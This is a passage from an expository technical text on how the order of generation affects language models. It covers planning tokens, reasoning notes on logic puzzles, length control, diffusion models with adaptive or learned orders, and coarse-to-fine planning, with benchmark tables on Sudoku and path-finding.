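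More tokens also give a model more computation before each step, whatever the tokens mean. Wang and colleagues therefore included a comparison in which the same uninformative tokens stood before every step. These are the average accuracies, with the planning tokens from the additional network:

| Model | No added tokens | Same tokens before every step | Planning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 13.5% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
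| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 34.9% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 40.7% | 42.2% | 43.9% |

The averages cover three sets of mathematics problems and, for Llama 2, a set of questions that require several facts. Almost all of Phi's gain came from more tokens. For the Llama models, the content of the tokens accounted for more than half of the gain, but the gain was only about three points. Each planning token described only the next step, so the method gave the model little information about distant parts of the solution.

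In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models information from further ahead by changing the training data. In half of the data, they copied a later piece of each text to an earlier place, between two special markers. They left the other half and the network's architecture unchanged. When the trained model generates text, a program can insert the opening marker at an important point. The model then writes a goal, closes the marker and continues towards that goal. A user can also supply the goal.

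One of their tests was the path-finding task on which Bachmann and Nagarajan had criticized next-token training. Several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given end point. The first step is hard because it requires looking ahead, whereas each later step only follows the path. Another test asked the model to trace an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a network. Thankaraj and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and found these accuracies when they chose the copied pieces at random:

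| Task | Normal training | Rearranged data, no goal written | Model writes a goal | Correct goal supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, length 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 paths, length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 paths, length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| Groups, size 11 | 62% | 72% | 78% | 83% |
| Groups, size 15 | 27% | 48% | 51% | 54% |

With normal training, the model only guessed among the paths. Training on rearranged data let it solve the short paths even without writing a goal, so the benefit there came from the training rather than from notes. The model needed a written goal only for the longer paths, and a 3-billion-parameter version solved those without one, which suggests that larger networks can do more of the planning internally. *Semformer* (2024) reports nearly perfect accuracy on a similar path-finding task, using planning tokens that the model learns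 to fill with a compressed representation of what comes next.

The results on ordinary language were mixed. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on simple children's stories and had GPT-4 compare the stories they generated. When a user specified a later sentence as the goal, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories to those of a normally trained model prompted with examples in 77% of cases. Without a goal, it preferred them in only 40%, mostly because of their endings. The model also doesn't learn when to plan, because training deliberately ignores its predictions of the opening marker.

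### Reasoning models on puzzles

Reasoning models write much longer notes in ordinary language, and users can often turn these notes off, so the same model can be compared directly with and without them. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including sudoku. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and a choice in one corner of the grid can make another corner impossible to complete. The models had to give the whole solution as a list of moves in a single answer.

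OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 1 of the 300 puzzles (0.33%) with no reasoning. Its score rose with the amount of reasoning to 2.3%, 9.3%, 20.7% and, with the most, 27.0% (81 puzzles). With thinking turned on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.3% to 27.3%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.3% to 10.3%.

These effects are large, but it isn't clear that order causes them. The benchmark accepts the moves of a solution in any order, so a model without notes could start with the easiest cells, yet it still failed almost every time. It seems to have lacked room to work out the consequences of a move before committing to it.

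Even with notes, the models failed on most puzzles. Newer models have since replaced them all, so the scores do not show how well current models can do with notes.

Waugh also let models make moves one at a time, ask a program which rules the board broke, and start again. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 with the most reasoning rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking solved 30% of a smaller set of 30 puzzles, up from none in a single answer. The record of moves and error reports can serve as notes, but part of the gain must come from accurate feedback and the ability to undo mistakes. Some puzzle types stayed hard even with this help. Counting both methods, the best model solved every norinori puzzle but only a third of the sudokus and about 7% of the heyawake puzzles. No model solved a heyawake puzzle in a single answer.

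How much of its notes a model keeps can also matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on interactive games whose rules a player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the set-up preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two runs used different reasoning settings, and the games test exploration more than constraints on a text. Still, the difference suggests that a short summary can lose information the model needs later.

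### Writing to an exact length

A required number of words is a simple global constraint, but language models count badly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot count arbitrarily high unless it writes intermediate steps. It also cites letter-counting experiments in which accuracy rose from under 10% to 90–98% when the model received words as separate characters and reasoned step by step.

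In the paper's method, the model writes countdown markers into the text so that it can read how much remains at each point instead of keeping a hidden tally. These markers are notes inside the output, so a program has to remove them if the reader is not supposed to see them.

Notes written before the text are less effective for long pieces. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of length instructions, examined the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model adjusted its planned length while reasoning, but this stopped working for longer targets. One likely reason is that a model can easily draft and count 16 words in its notes, but a full draft of an 8,192-word piece would add another 8,192 words of writing.

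It is even harder to satisfy a constraint while preserving the original relative probabilities of the texts that meet it. To produce texts of exactly 500 words this way, the usual token-by-token method needs the total probability of all the ways to finish at that length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing such totals exactly is, in general, at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Neither notes of practical length nor a different order can remove that difficulty.

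### Costs and failures

Notes take time and money, and many tasks do not need them. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which additional reasoning generally helped with arithmetic, formal logic, algorithms and strategic games. It brought little or no benefit in 72 other subject areas, and it sometimes made answers to simple factual questions worse. In Waugh's tests on hard constraints, which used a checking program, the median attempt took 17 minutes and the longest 14.3 hours. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting cost $9.74 per attempt.

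Limiting the notes does not always save tokens. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes small models that had to stop thinking after 500 tokens. Their complete responses often ran to 2,000 tokens or more, longer than with a 1,000-token limit, because cutting the thinking short sometimes made the final solution much longer. A model cannot move its working into the answer if the format allows only a short answer.

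The notes may also be wrong, and a left-to-right model can't erase a mistake, although it can write a correction later. For some problems, a program can check each step. In a logic-grid puzzle, for example, the solver matches people with attributes using a list of clues. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol own a cat, a dog and a fish, Bob owns the dog, and Alice does not own the cat. "Carol owns the cat" is a correct deduction, while "Alice owns the dog" contradicts the clues. "Bob does not own the fish" is true but adds nothing once the model has noted that he owns the dog. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver during training to identify and reward steps that are both valid and new. Few requirements on ordinary prose are precise enough for such a check.

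A note helps only if it is correct and the model follows it. In the path-finding experiment of Thankaraj and colleagues, any point on the correct path is enough to identify that path. Yet with two paths of length 10, the model failed in 9% of cases when the researchers supplied such a point, exactly as often as when it wrote its own. Better planning would not have corrected those failures. Another version of the model, always trained on points from the same place in the path, had trouble writing the point instead. It reached 100% when it was given the point but only 57% when it had to write one.

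### Putting the reasoning before the answer

Some systems require output in a fixed data format and leave no room for notes. A schema formally describes such a format by listing its fields, such as "prices" and "total", and the kind of value that belongs in each. Tools that enforce a schema usually make the model write the fields in the schema's order. A developer who puts "total" first may therefore force the model to state a sum before it has written the prices.

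The simplest remedy is to put the fields in the order of the reasoning. An invoice schema, for example, should list the prices before the total. If the answer requires more work, the developer can add a text field for reasoning before the answer and have a program delete the reasoning later. A reasoning field after the answer cannot help an autoregressive model find that answer, because the model has already written it. The answer-first experiments by Yu and colleagues show how much order can matter when a model has no other notes.

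Changing the order in which a model writes fields often causes no problems. In JSON, the most common format for structured output, the order of the fields in an object carries no meaning, so most programs that read the data will be unaffected. If the final layout is fixed, a program can rearrange the fields afterward. Similarly, if a report has to open with a summary, the model can write the chapters first and the summary last, and a program can move the summary to the front. If the model can write notes before the formatted output starts, the order of the fields should matter less, although a long set of fields can still depend on details that the notes left out.

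Rearrangement works only if the developer knows which parts depend on which. It also fails when two parts depend on each other. For example, a table of contents lists the page where each chapter starts, but the longer the table is, the later the chapters start. In such cases, the model has to work out both parts in its notes, or write a first version and correct it.

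## The case for letting the model choose its own order

The total on an invoice always depends on the prices, so a developer can put the prices first. In a Sudoku, the easiest cell to fill first varies by puzzle, so no fixed order suits them all. Some researchers therefore want the model to choose an order for each output as it generates. Their best evidence comes from small networks trained on puzzles, where a good order can raise accuracy from under 10% to about 90%.

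### Filling the most certain blank first

Without extra training, a masked diffusion model can use an adaptive order, which means filling the most certain blank first. Like iLLaDA, it predicts every blank, keeps only the most certain predictions (here one at a time), and predicts the remaining blanks again. A scoring rule determines which prediction is most certain. The simplest rule uses the probability of the most likely token. Kim and colleagues proposed the margin rule, which subtracts the probability of the second most likely token from that of the first.

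A small Sudoku shows how the rules can differ. Suppose the grid has four rows, four columns and four two-by-two boxes, each of which must contain the digits 1 to 4. The top row reads 1, A, B, 4, and the left column reads 1, C, 2, 4 from top to bottom. The column leaves only 3 for C. A and B must be 2 and 3 in some order, and because A shares a box with C, A has to be 2. A network that can't yet combine these two deductions might produce the following probabilities, with B slightly less certain than A:

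| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Highest probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

With the highest-probability rule, the model fills A first and puts a 3 there. No digit then fits C, and the model can't erase the 3. With the margin rule, the model fills C first, and then only 2 fits A.

The margin rule is a rule of thumb and not always safer. If the probabilities in the table were accurate, C would be wrong 51% of the time and A 50%. The rule works here because A is nearly tied between digits for a real reason, which is that the answer depends on another cell, while C has probability spread over wrong digits only because the network is imprecise.

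### Results on Sudoku and Zebra puzzles

Kim and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on Sudokus and Zebra puzzles, a kind of logic-grid puzzle. Seven fixed strategies could solve every Sudoku in the training data and the ordinary test. A harder test used about a million Sudokus that required some other strategy or trial and error. The autoregressive networks had 42 million parameters, while the diffusion networks had 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles.

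| Model and order | Sudoku | Zebra | Hard Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, left to right | 9.73% | 80.31% | not given |
| Autoregressive, trained on a solver's order | 87.18% | 91.17% | 32.57% |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 76.9% | 3.62% |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51% | 98.5% | 9.44% |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin first | 89.49% | 98.3% | 49.88% |

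Autoregressive generation did not itself prevent success on the ordinary Sudokus. The autoregressive model's accuracy rose from 9.73% to 87.18% when its training data showed the order in which a solver fills each grid, although it still produced one token at a time and never revised earlier ones. The diffusion model's main achievement was finding a good order without such examples, using a seventh of the parameters.

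The diffusion model's flexibility helped only when it had a good rule for choosing where to write next. In a random order, it did slightly worse than the left-to-right model on both kinds of puzzle. On the hard Sudokus, the margin rule still did clearly better than the solver's order but failed half the time. Some of these puzzles require trial and error, so a model that can erase digits suits them better than one that can only choose where to write next.

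### The effect of random noise

The large gap between the two scoring rules on Sudoku turns out to depend on a detail of the sampling procedure. Kim and colleagues added random noise to the certainty scores before choosing a blank. Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, repeated the Sudoku experiment with and without this noise:

| Rule | Without noise | With noise |
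|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 92.63% | 18.71% |
| Largest margin first | 92.18% | 91.53% |

Without noise, the highest-probability rule works as well as the margin rule, but the margin rule tolerates noise better. This may be partly because its scores are further apart. A cell with one certain digit scores 1 under both rules, while a cell split equally between two digits scores 0.5 under the highest-probability rule and 0 under the margin rule. Noise therefore has to close a gap twice as large before the margin rule picks the wrong cell. If noise of the kind and size that Kim and colleagues describe is added directly to these scores, the ambiguous cell outscores the certain one in about 27% of comparisons under the highest-probability rule and 12% under the margin rule. This calculation is too crude to explain the whole difference in performance between the rules.

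Noise may also help explain an earlier disagreement. Kim and colleagues note that Ye and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on Sudoku with the highest-probability rule and a network of the same size, and infer that Ye's puzzles were much easier. That may be true, but a less noisy procedure would also have raised the score.

### The price of training on every order

A masked diffusion model can fill its blanks in any order because it has trained on every pattern of blanks. Kim and colleagues argue that some of these patterns require predictions that no efficient algorithm can make well, even for data that is easy to generate.

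The argument uses a family of artificial texts called "latents-and-observations" distributions. Each text contains independent random tokens, which serve as seeds, and other tokens, the observations, which are simple functions of the seeds. A model that writes the seeds first has an easy task throughout, because it picks each seed at random and then computes each observation. But training on random blanks also hides the seeds and requires the network to recover them from whatever observations remain visible.

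For example, let each seed be one of five colours, and let each observation record whether two particular seeds have different colours. When all the seeds and most of the observations are hidden, the network has to find a colouring that fits the visible observations. A few visible differences per seed give almost no information about the colours, while many allow efficient algorithms to recover much of the colouring. When the average is between about 13.2 and 16 visible differences per seed, the observations contain useful information that efficient algorithms apparently can't extract.

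Researchers already knew that a cryptographic hash would produce such difficulties. The new examples need no cryptography, and the hard cases include patterns of blanks that are typical at some stage of generation. However, the colouring result depends on an unproved prediction from statistical physics about the limits of efficient algorithms. Kim and colleagues give two other constructions, one of which relies on a different unproved assumption, about noisy parity checks, while the other covers only a restricted class of algorithms.

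They also tested whether an adaptive order avoids the hard predictions. Each observation stated whether three particular seeds were not all equal, which is true 75% of the time for random seeds with two possible values. With 25 seeds and 275 observations, the observations were correct 78.06% of the time under a random order and 93.76% under the margin rule. With 100 seeds and 200 observations, the figures were 62.84% and 88.91%. A random order can do worse than always writing "not all equal" because it often fixes observations before the seeds they depend on.

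To measure how token order affects prediction on real text, Kim and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive transformers on web text with its tokens rearranged. For each network, they rearranged every text in the same way, so the network always predicted positions in the same scrambled order. For a given amount of training computation, a completely random rearrangement led to worse predictions than the normal order. Rearrangements made with about 205 or 45 random swaps in a text of 2,048 tokens gave results in between, with fewer swaps giving results closer to normal.

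A masked diffusion model trained on all orders also predicted text worse than the left-to-right model, but not much worse than the models trained on a single scrambled order. Kim and colleagues suggest that learning many related tasks together helps. When they scored text with one 170-million-parameter diffusion model, the loss per token was 3.171 from left to right and 3.245 in a random order, so the probability per token was about 7% lower in the random order.

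These experiments measure how much worse a model does when it has to learn every order, including many that nobody would choose. They don't compare left-to-right order with other sensible orders, such as writing the chapters of a report before its summary. An adaptive order lets the model avoid the hard blanks during generation, but part of its training still went into learning to fill them.

### Finding a path from its end

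Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task shows more clearly why order can matter. Suppose the correct path from the start to the goal is 63, 44, 7, 52, and the model receives all the connections in random order.

Only the first step is hard when the network generates the path forwards. Several points are connected to 63, and to pick the right one, 44, the network has to trace the path from 52 to 7 and from 7 to 44 within a single prediction. Every step is easy when it generates the path backwards, because only one connection leads into 52, from 7, and only one leads into 7, from 44.

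In 2024 experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that left-to-right models guessed the first step of a path but succeeded when they had to write the path in reverse. They attributed the failure to training, when the network sees the correct earlier tokens and can predict every point after the first step by following the connections. It gets most of the path right without learning to plan, and only one token per path, the first step, trains it to look ahead.

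In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared autoregressive and diffusion models with nearly identical networks on finding a path through a graph. Both kinds could learn the task, but as the graphs grew, the autoregressive models needed far more examples. When the diffusion model filled in one blank at a time, it worked backward from the goal to the start, although nobody had taught it to.

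Three variations of the task suggest that this order caused the advantage. In one, both models wrote the path in reverse. In another, they produced only the first two points, so the diffusion model could not use the later points as intermediate steps. In the last, they received the first two points as a hint. In all three, the two models needed similar numbers of examples. The diffusion model learned faster only when it could replace one long deduction with a series of short ones.

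Trainin and colleagues also built graphs with several choices at both ends and gave the model one point in the middle of the correct path. The diffusion model started at that point and worked outwards in both directions, so it was not simply biased towards going backwards.

Their results also show that left-to-right models can learn to look ahead. With up to 50 million different examples, autoregressive models exceeded 95% accuracy in most settings if they were also trained to predict the description of the graph. They failed when trained on the same number of examples to predict only the path. Earlier studies had used at most 200,000 examples, repeated several times. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but the diffusion models still outperformed the autoregressive ones.

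The problem therefore lies largely in the training, but not entirely, since even 50 million examples were not always enough for the left-to-right model on some of the larger graphs. A developer can often avoid the problem more easily. Rearranging the training data solved similar tasks in Thankaraj and colleagues' experiments, and a model that can make notes could write the path backwards in them and then copy it out forwards. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model had found an efficient shortcut and had not learned to look ahead.

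### Tasks that favour different orders

In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that masked diffusion does not perform best on every task of this kind, which suggests that flexible order is not always better. They trained networks of matched size from scratch on path-finding, Sudoku and in-context linear regression.

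In the regression task, the model is given 20 lists of numbers, each followed by a weighted sum of its entries. The weights are hidden but are the same for every list. The model must then give the sums for 20 new lists. To do this, it must match each sum precisely with the list next to it, which favours a model that attends to nearby tokens in a steady order.

Wang and colleagues also designed two hybrids. Jigsaw divides the output into blocks, chooses the block with the lowest average uncertainty, and writes its tokens from left to right. Scatter writes the first token of every block, then the second token of every block, and so on. These are the results, with path-finding on five paths of length 5:

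| Model | Regression | Path-finding | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | almost no error | about 20%, as good as guessing | 0% |
| Masked diffusion | large errors with lists of 20 numbers | nearly 100% in successful runs | nearly 100% |
| Block diffusion | large errors with lists of 20 numbers | nearly 100% | about 85% |
| Jigsaw | almost no error | unstable, poor | nearly 100% |
| Scatter | moderate errors with lists of 20 numbers | nearly 100% | about 85% |

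Jigsaw's failure at path-finding shows how much the order of individual tokens matters. The model correctly identified the block next to the goal as the easiest, but it had to write that block from left to right, so it had to predict the first token before the later ones it depended on. With single-token blocks, it solved the task perfectly.

Kim and colleagues raised an autoregressive model's Sudoku score from 9.73% to 87.18% by supplying a solver's order. The autoregressive model's 0% on Sudoku resembles their score without that order, and does not show what such models can do with a better one.

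Masked diffusion was also less reliable than its best scores suggest. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on path-finding eight times with different random starting values. In some runs the model solved the task, but in others it never learned to work backwards and kept guessing forwards. Training on patterns of blanks that favoured one direction did not reliably fix this. Only the backward order makes the task easy, and whether a model trained on all orders learns to use it seems to depend partly on chance.

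Trainin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in full-size language models, using three established benchmarks: Sudoku, trip planning and Countdown, a number game that Ye and colleagues had used to test diffusion models. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target, so an early step can make the target unreachable. The diffusion models Dream-7B and DiffusionGemma did better on Countdown and Sudoku than the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4. On trip planning, Dream was competitive but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, mainly because it did not follow the required answer format.

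This is only weak evidence about order, because the models also differed in size, training data and later tuning, as Trainin and colleagues acknowledge. The Sudokus were also small. Dream's answers were limited to 24 tokens, and a standard grid has 81 cells.

### Learning the order

The scoring rules look only one step ahead. Filling an easy cell may not make any other cell easier, while filling a slightly harder one may determine half the grid. Several groups have therefore trained a model to choose the order.

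Mohamud and colleagues added a small network with about 50,000 parameters to an already trained diffusion model. The network learned to favour the blanks that the diffusion model was likely to fill correctly. With this learned order, the model solved 93.75% of the Sudokus with noise and 93.79% without it. Without noise, the learned order was only about one percentage point better than the simple highest-probability rule.

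They also tested an ideal order. At each step, they used the correct solution to find the blank whose correct digit had the highest probability under the diffusion model, and filled that one. The model solved every Sudoku in this order. The network therefore had enough information to solve them all, although no real system could choose the order this way.

Satisfiability problems left less room for improvement. On formulas with nine variables from a dataset by Ye and colleagues, a random order solved 87.23%, the margin rule 88.33% and the learned order 89.00%, all with noise. Even choosing the order based on the correct solution solved only 93.90%. Training the diffusion model together with the small network raised the learned order to 90.57%.

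Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, trained a small network to optimize the whole order. They revealed the correct solution one cell at a time and rewarded orders in which the diffusion model gave that solution a high probability. In the small Sudoku above, revealing C and then A might give the solution a probability of 0.49 × 1 = 0.49, because A becomes certain once C is known. Revealing A first might give it only 0.48 × 0.49, or about 0.24, if the diffusion model fails to use A when it predicts C. By the chain rule, every order would receive the same reward if the diffusion model were perfect, so a learned order is useful only because the model's predictions are imperfect.

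Xu and colleagues tested this method on Sudoku with a diffusion model of about 1 billion parameters:

| Order | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Random | 62.7% |
| Human solving order | 76.6% |
| Largest margin first | 80.0% |
| Lowest entropy first | 81.0% |
| Highest probability first | 82.0% |
| Learned order | 91.8% |

The order a human expert would use did worse than all three scoring rules. But when Xu and colleagues trained the diffusion model further on solutions revealed in the human order, its accuracy with that order rose from 76.6% to 97.8%. The same kind of training on the learned order raised accuracy from 91.8% to 97.5%. No order was best for every model, and training on a particular order mattered more than the choice between these two. A developer who already knows a sensible order may gain more by training on it than by searching for another.

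Both groups started with a diffusion model that had been trained on random patterns of blanks, so compute had already been spent on every order. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, tried to reduce this compute by learning the order and the predictions together from the start. During training, one small network uses the complete text to give each token a priority. The complete text doesn't exist yet during generation, so another network learns to reproduce those priorities from the unfinished text alone.

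The priorities also control which tokens stay visible and how much each prediction counts in training, which focuses the main network's training on the predictions it will need to make. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. On web text, this method achieved a perplexity of at most 20.4, compared with 23.2 for standard masked diffusion and 17.5 for an autoregressive model, so learning the order closed about half the gap between the two.

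### From small puzzles to language

The puzzle experiments show that a model can sometimes avoid a hard prediction by making easier ones first, and that it can find such an order without instruction. Their exact figures are less reliable, since the reported Sudoku accuracy for the highest-probability rule alone ranges from 18.51% to 100%, depending on the puzzles, the network and the noise.

Sudoku also suits adaptive order unusually well. Every cell has a fixed place, and a correct digit in an easy cell can only narrow the choices elsewhere. In prose, a model may not know how many words a sentence will need, and the easiest blanks may be commas or common words that determine little of the content. Certainty can be misleading even in arithmetic. In the answer-first experiments of Yu and colleagues, LLaDA often fixed its answer before writing most of its working.

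A Sudoku has one correct solution, so a model that finds it has achieved both validity and fidelity, but most requests for text have many good answers. Kim and colleagues found that always filling the blank the model was most certain about often made generated text less varied, so they added noise to the certainty scores. On Sudoku, the same kind of noise made the highest-probability rule perform very badly. A setting that works well for puzzles may therefore work poorly for prose.

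The autoregressive models in these puzzle experiments also did not write notes before filling in the grid. A reasoning model can use notes to work through a puzzle in any order before it answers, so the low scores of small left-to-right models are weak evidence of how well a reasoning model would do. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same amount of computation and let the autoregressive one use some of it for notes.

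Many practical diffusion models generate long texts in blocks from left to right, which limits their choice of order. When Trainin and colleagues split a path of ten points into two blocks of five, the diffusion model filled the first block forwards, because the end of the path lay outside that block, and filled the second mostly backwards. A model writing a long report this way could choose its order within a paragraph but would still have to write the opening summary before the chapters.

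## The case for settling the outline before the details

Coarse-to-fine generation can make a report's opening summary agree with chapters the model has not yet written. The summary and the chapters usually depend on each other through a few decisions, such as the main finding, the dates and the total cost. If a plan fixes those decisions first, the model can make each part match the plan, and the parts will then match each other. A test on Sudoku supports this, but most studies of planning models measured only the general quality of the text or the speed of writing it.

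### What the plan has to contain

A coarse-to-fine model draws a plan z from p(z) and then a text x from p(x | z). If the text has K parts, the plan carries enough information to make them independent when

p(x₁, …, x_K | z) = p(x₁ | z) · p(x₂ | z) · … · p(x_K | z)

This means that a writer who knows the plan learns nothing more about one part by reading the others.

Suppose two chapters each give the month in which a product goes on sale, and all 12 months are equally likely. If the model writes the chapters separately from a plan that only requires both to mention the launch, the months match one time in 12. They match one time in three if the plan specifies the quarter, and always if it specifies the month. To preserve fidelity, the model also has to give each month an equal chance when it chooses one for the plan.

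If the plan for the three-price invoice specifies only a total of 6, and the model draws each price independently with the right probabilities for that price alone, the prices add up to 6 with a probability of only 99/343, or about 29%. A model that writes the prices one after another avoids this, because the last price can depend on the first two. Parallel writing therefore needs a more detailed plan than sequential writing.

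### Function words first

In 2018, Ford and colleagues tested which words a model should generate first. They tried several ways of splitting a vocabulary of 65,536 words into two groups, one for the template and one for the gaps. When function words come first, the template for "Scotland's next game is a friendly" is "_ 's _ _ is a _". For a given split, each sentence has exactly one template, so its probability is p(template) · p(remaining words | template), with no sum over possible templates.

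They trained the models on a large collection of news sentences and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

| Words in the template | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Function words | 40.1 |
| Common words | 40.9 |
| No template, ordinary left-to-right model | 41.7 |
| Content words | 42.4 |
| Rare words | 43.1 |
| Arbitrary half of the vocabulary | 45.2 |
| No template, larger left-to-right model | 39.7 |

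The arbitrary split did worst, so writing in two passes does not help by itself. The larger left-to-right model, which had as many parameters as the two-pass models, outperformed all of them.

Ford and colleagues offered two explanations for why generating function words first worked well. Deciding the grammar of a sentence first may be easier, or postponing rare words may help because fewer later predictions then depend on an unlikely event. They could not tell which was right. If the second is right, it counts against starting with an outline, which typically puts rare and specific words first. But the experiment covered only single sentences. In a long document, distant parts may need to share a rare name, which would be a reason to choose it early.

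Modern diffusion models can generate text in nearly the opposite order, with details before structure. *What Gets Unmasked First?* (2026) recorded the order in which LLaDA and Dream-7B filled in blanks when turning sets of facts into prose. They filled in the names of people and things first, then relations and function words, and finally the tokens that structure the text. The names were probably the easiest to fill in because the input already contained them. After further training on the task, the models began to place the ends of sentences too early in decoding, which set the text's length before its content. A change to the decoding procedure recovered up to 9.4 points on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with reference texts.

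### Planning the parts and writing them in parallel

Israel, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Diffusion*, use an outline mainly to save time. Their model answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes a plan from left to right, giving each part a topic of at most three words and an approximate length. For a question about the aurora borealis, the plan was "definition" (30 tokens), "description" (30) and "location" (10).
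2. A program turns the plan into three rows of blanks of those lengths.
3. The same model fills all the rows at the same time by diffusion, and the program removes the plan.

The model can also write a marker that makes it wait until the parts planned so far are finished before it plans more. This lets a total at the end of an invoice depend on the finished items, though a total at the top can do so only if the plan already contains it.

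Israel and colleagues trained Dream-7B on a set of instructions and responses, after Google's Gemini had marked the parts and topics in each response. They then tested it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better. The opponent was the best autoregressive version of the same model, which by definition scores 50%:

| Method | Win rate | Speed relative to autoregressive |
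|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 50.0% | 1 |
| Planned, parts can read each other while the model fills them | 49.2% | 1.27 |
| Planned, parts fully independent | 44.6% | 1.81 |
| Diffusion without a plan, one step per token | 52.6% | 0.04 |

The paper reports losses of 0.87 and 5.4 percentage points. The gap between the two planned versions suggests that a few words per part left out some of the information each part needed about the others. Those few words still mattered. In a shorter training run, removing the topics from the plan halved the win rate, from 46.65% to 23.33%.

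These tests measured general quality and speed, not whether distant parts of an answer agreed. Gemini was prompted to mark parts that a model could write independently, so the method best suits answers with few constraints between parts. An answer with three separate facts about the aurora is much easier to divide than a contract whose clauses refer to each other.

### Plans without words

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAR-LDM, a left-to-right model that pauses after the prompt to plan the continuation. The plan is a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The model starts from random numbers, refines them over 50 steps, and converts the result into eight vectors that guide its next-token predictions. The plan covers the whole continuation,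 unlike the planning tokens that describe only the next step of a solution.

To see what the plan contains, Lovelace and colleagues gave the model the opening "I went to the carnival and" along with the embedding of a known continuation. The embedding raised the probabilities most for words central to the story, such as "ring toss", "gold fish" and the fish's name, "Flash".

STAR-LDM has 956 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared STAR-LDM's endings for 200 short stories with those of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and chose STAR-LDM's more than 70% of the time for coherence and common sense. The two models were trained on different data, so STAR-LDM's plan may not explain the whole difference.

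A small additional network can also push the plan towards a property of the whole text, such as a negative tone or less toxic language, without retraining the main model. This is the closest the study comes to a global constraint, but the network only makes the property more likely. Lovelace and colleagues did not test exact requirements. An embedding that largely ignores differences in wording would probably store an exact detail, such as an invoice total, poorly.

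### Rough meanings before exact words

*Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the coarse-to-fine idea to each word separately. Its diffusion model first replaces a blank with a group of related words, then later picks a word from that group. A blank might become "some animal" before it becomes "dog". The model uses, for example, 64 or 128 groups. On web text, this method lowered perplexity to at most 23.25, from 27.39 for a masked diffusion model trained on the same amount of data. A small autoregressive model trained on twice as much data reached 16.11.

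Choosing a group is an early commitment because, by default, the final word has to come from it. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained some versions with some groups deliberately wrong. Generative perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is to another model, fell from 144.2 to 69.76 with 10% wrong groups and to 54.15 with 20%. But when they let the 10% version choose words outside the group, perplexity rose to 184.0. The benefit seems to have come from tolerating mistakes elsewhere in the text rather than from escaping a wrong group.

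Generative perplexity is an unreliable measure of quality because repetitive text is easy to predict. In tests by Kumbong and colleagues, an autoregressive model that always chose the most probable token scored 1.07, far better than the 14.15 of real web text, but its output had very little variety.

### A test on Sudoku

Kumbong and colleagues tested a global constraint. Their model generates a text as several levels of codes. Each level adds a correction to the sum of the earlier ones, so later levels can revise earlier choices. In one 11-level translation from German, the word "concern" appeared at level 3, disappeared three times and returned for good at level 10. During training, the researchers replaced some earlier codes with random ones to prepare the model for its own mistakes.

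They trained a version with 25 million parameters on Sudokus that gave 40, 35 or 30 of the 81 digits, and compared it with published results for models of similar size. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved completely:

| Model | 40 digits given | 35 given | 30 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, most probable token | 14.6% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 92.0% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
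| Best other diffusion-type model (FMLM+) | 97.7% | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| Coarse-to-fine codes | 99.5% | 96.5% | 86.1% |

The coarse-to-fine model needed 12 steps, compared with 128 for the autoregressive and masked diffusion models. The autoregressive model did not have the solver's order that had helped in Kim and colleagues' tests, so its low scores don't show that autoregressive generation itself is the limit. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the coarse plan and how much from being able to correct it.

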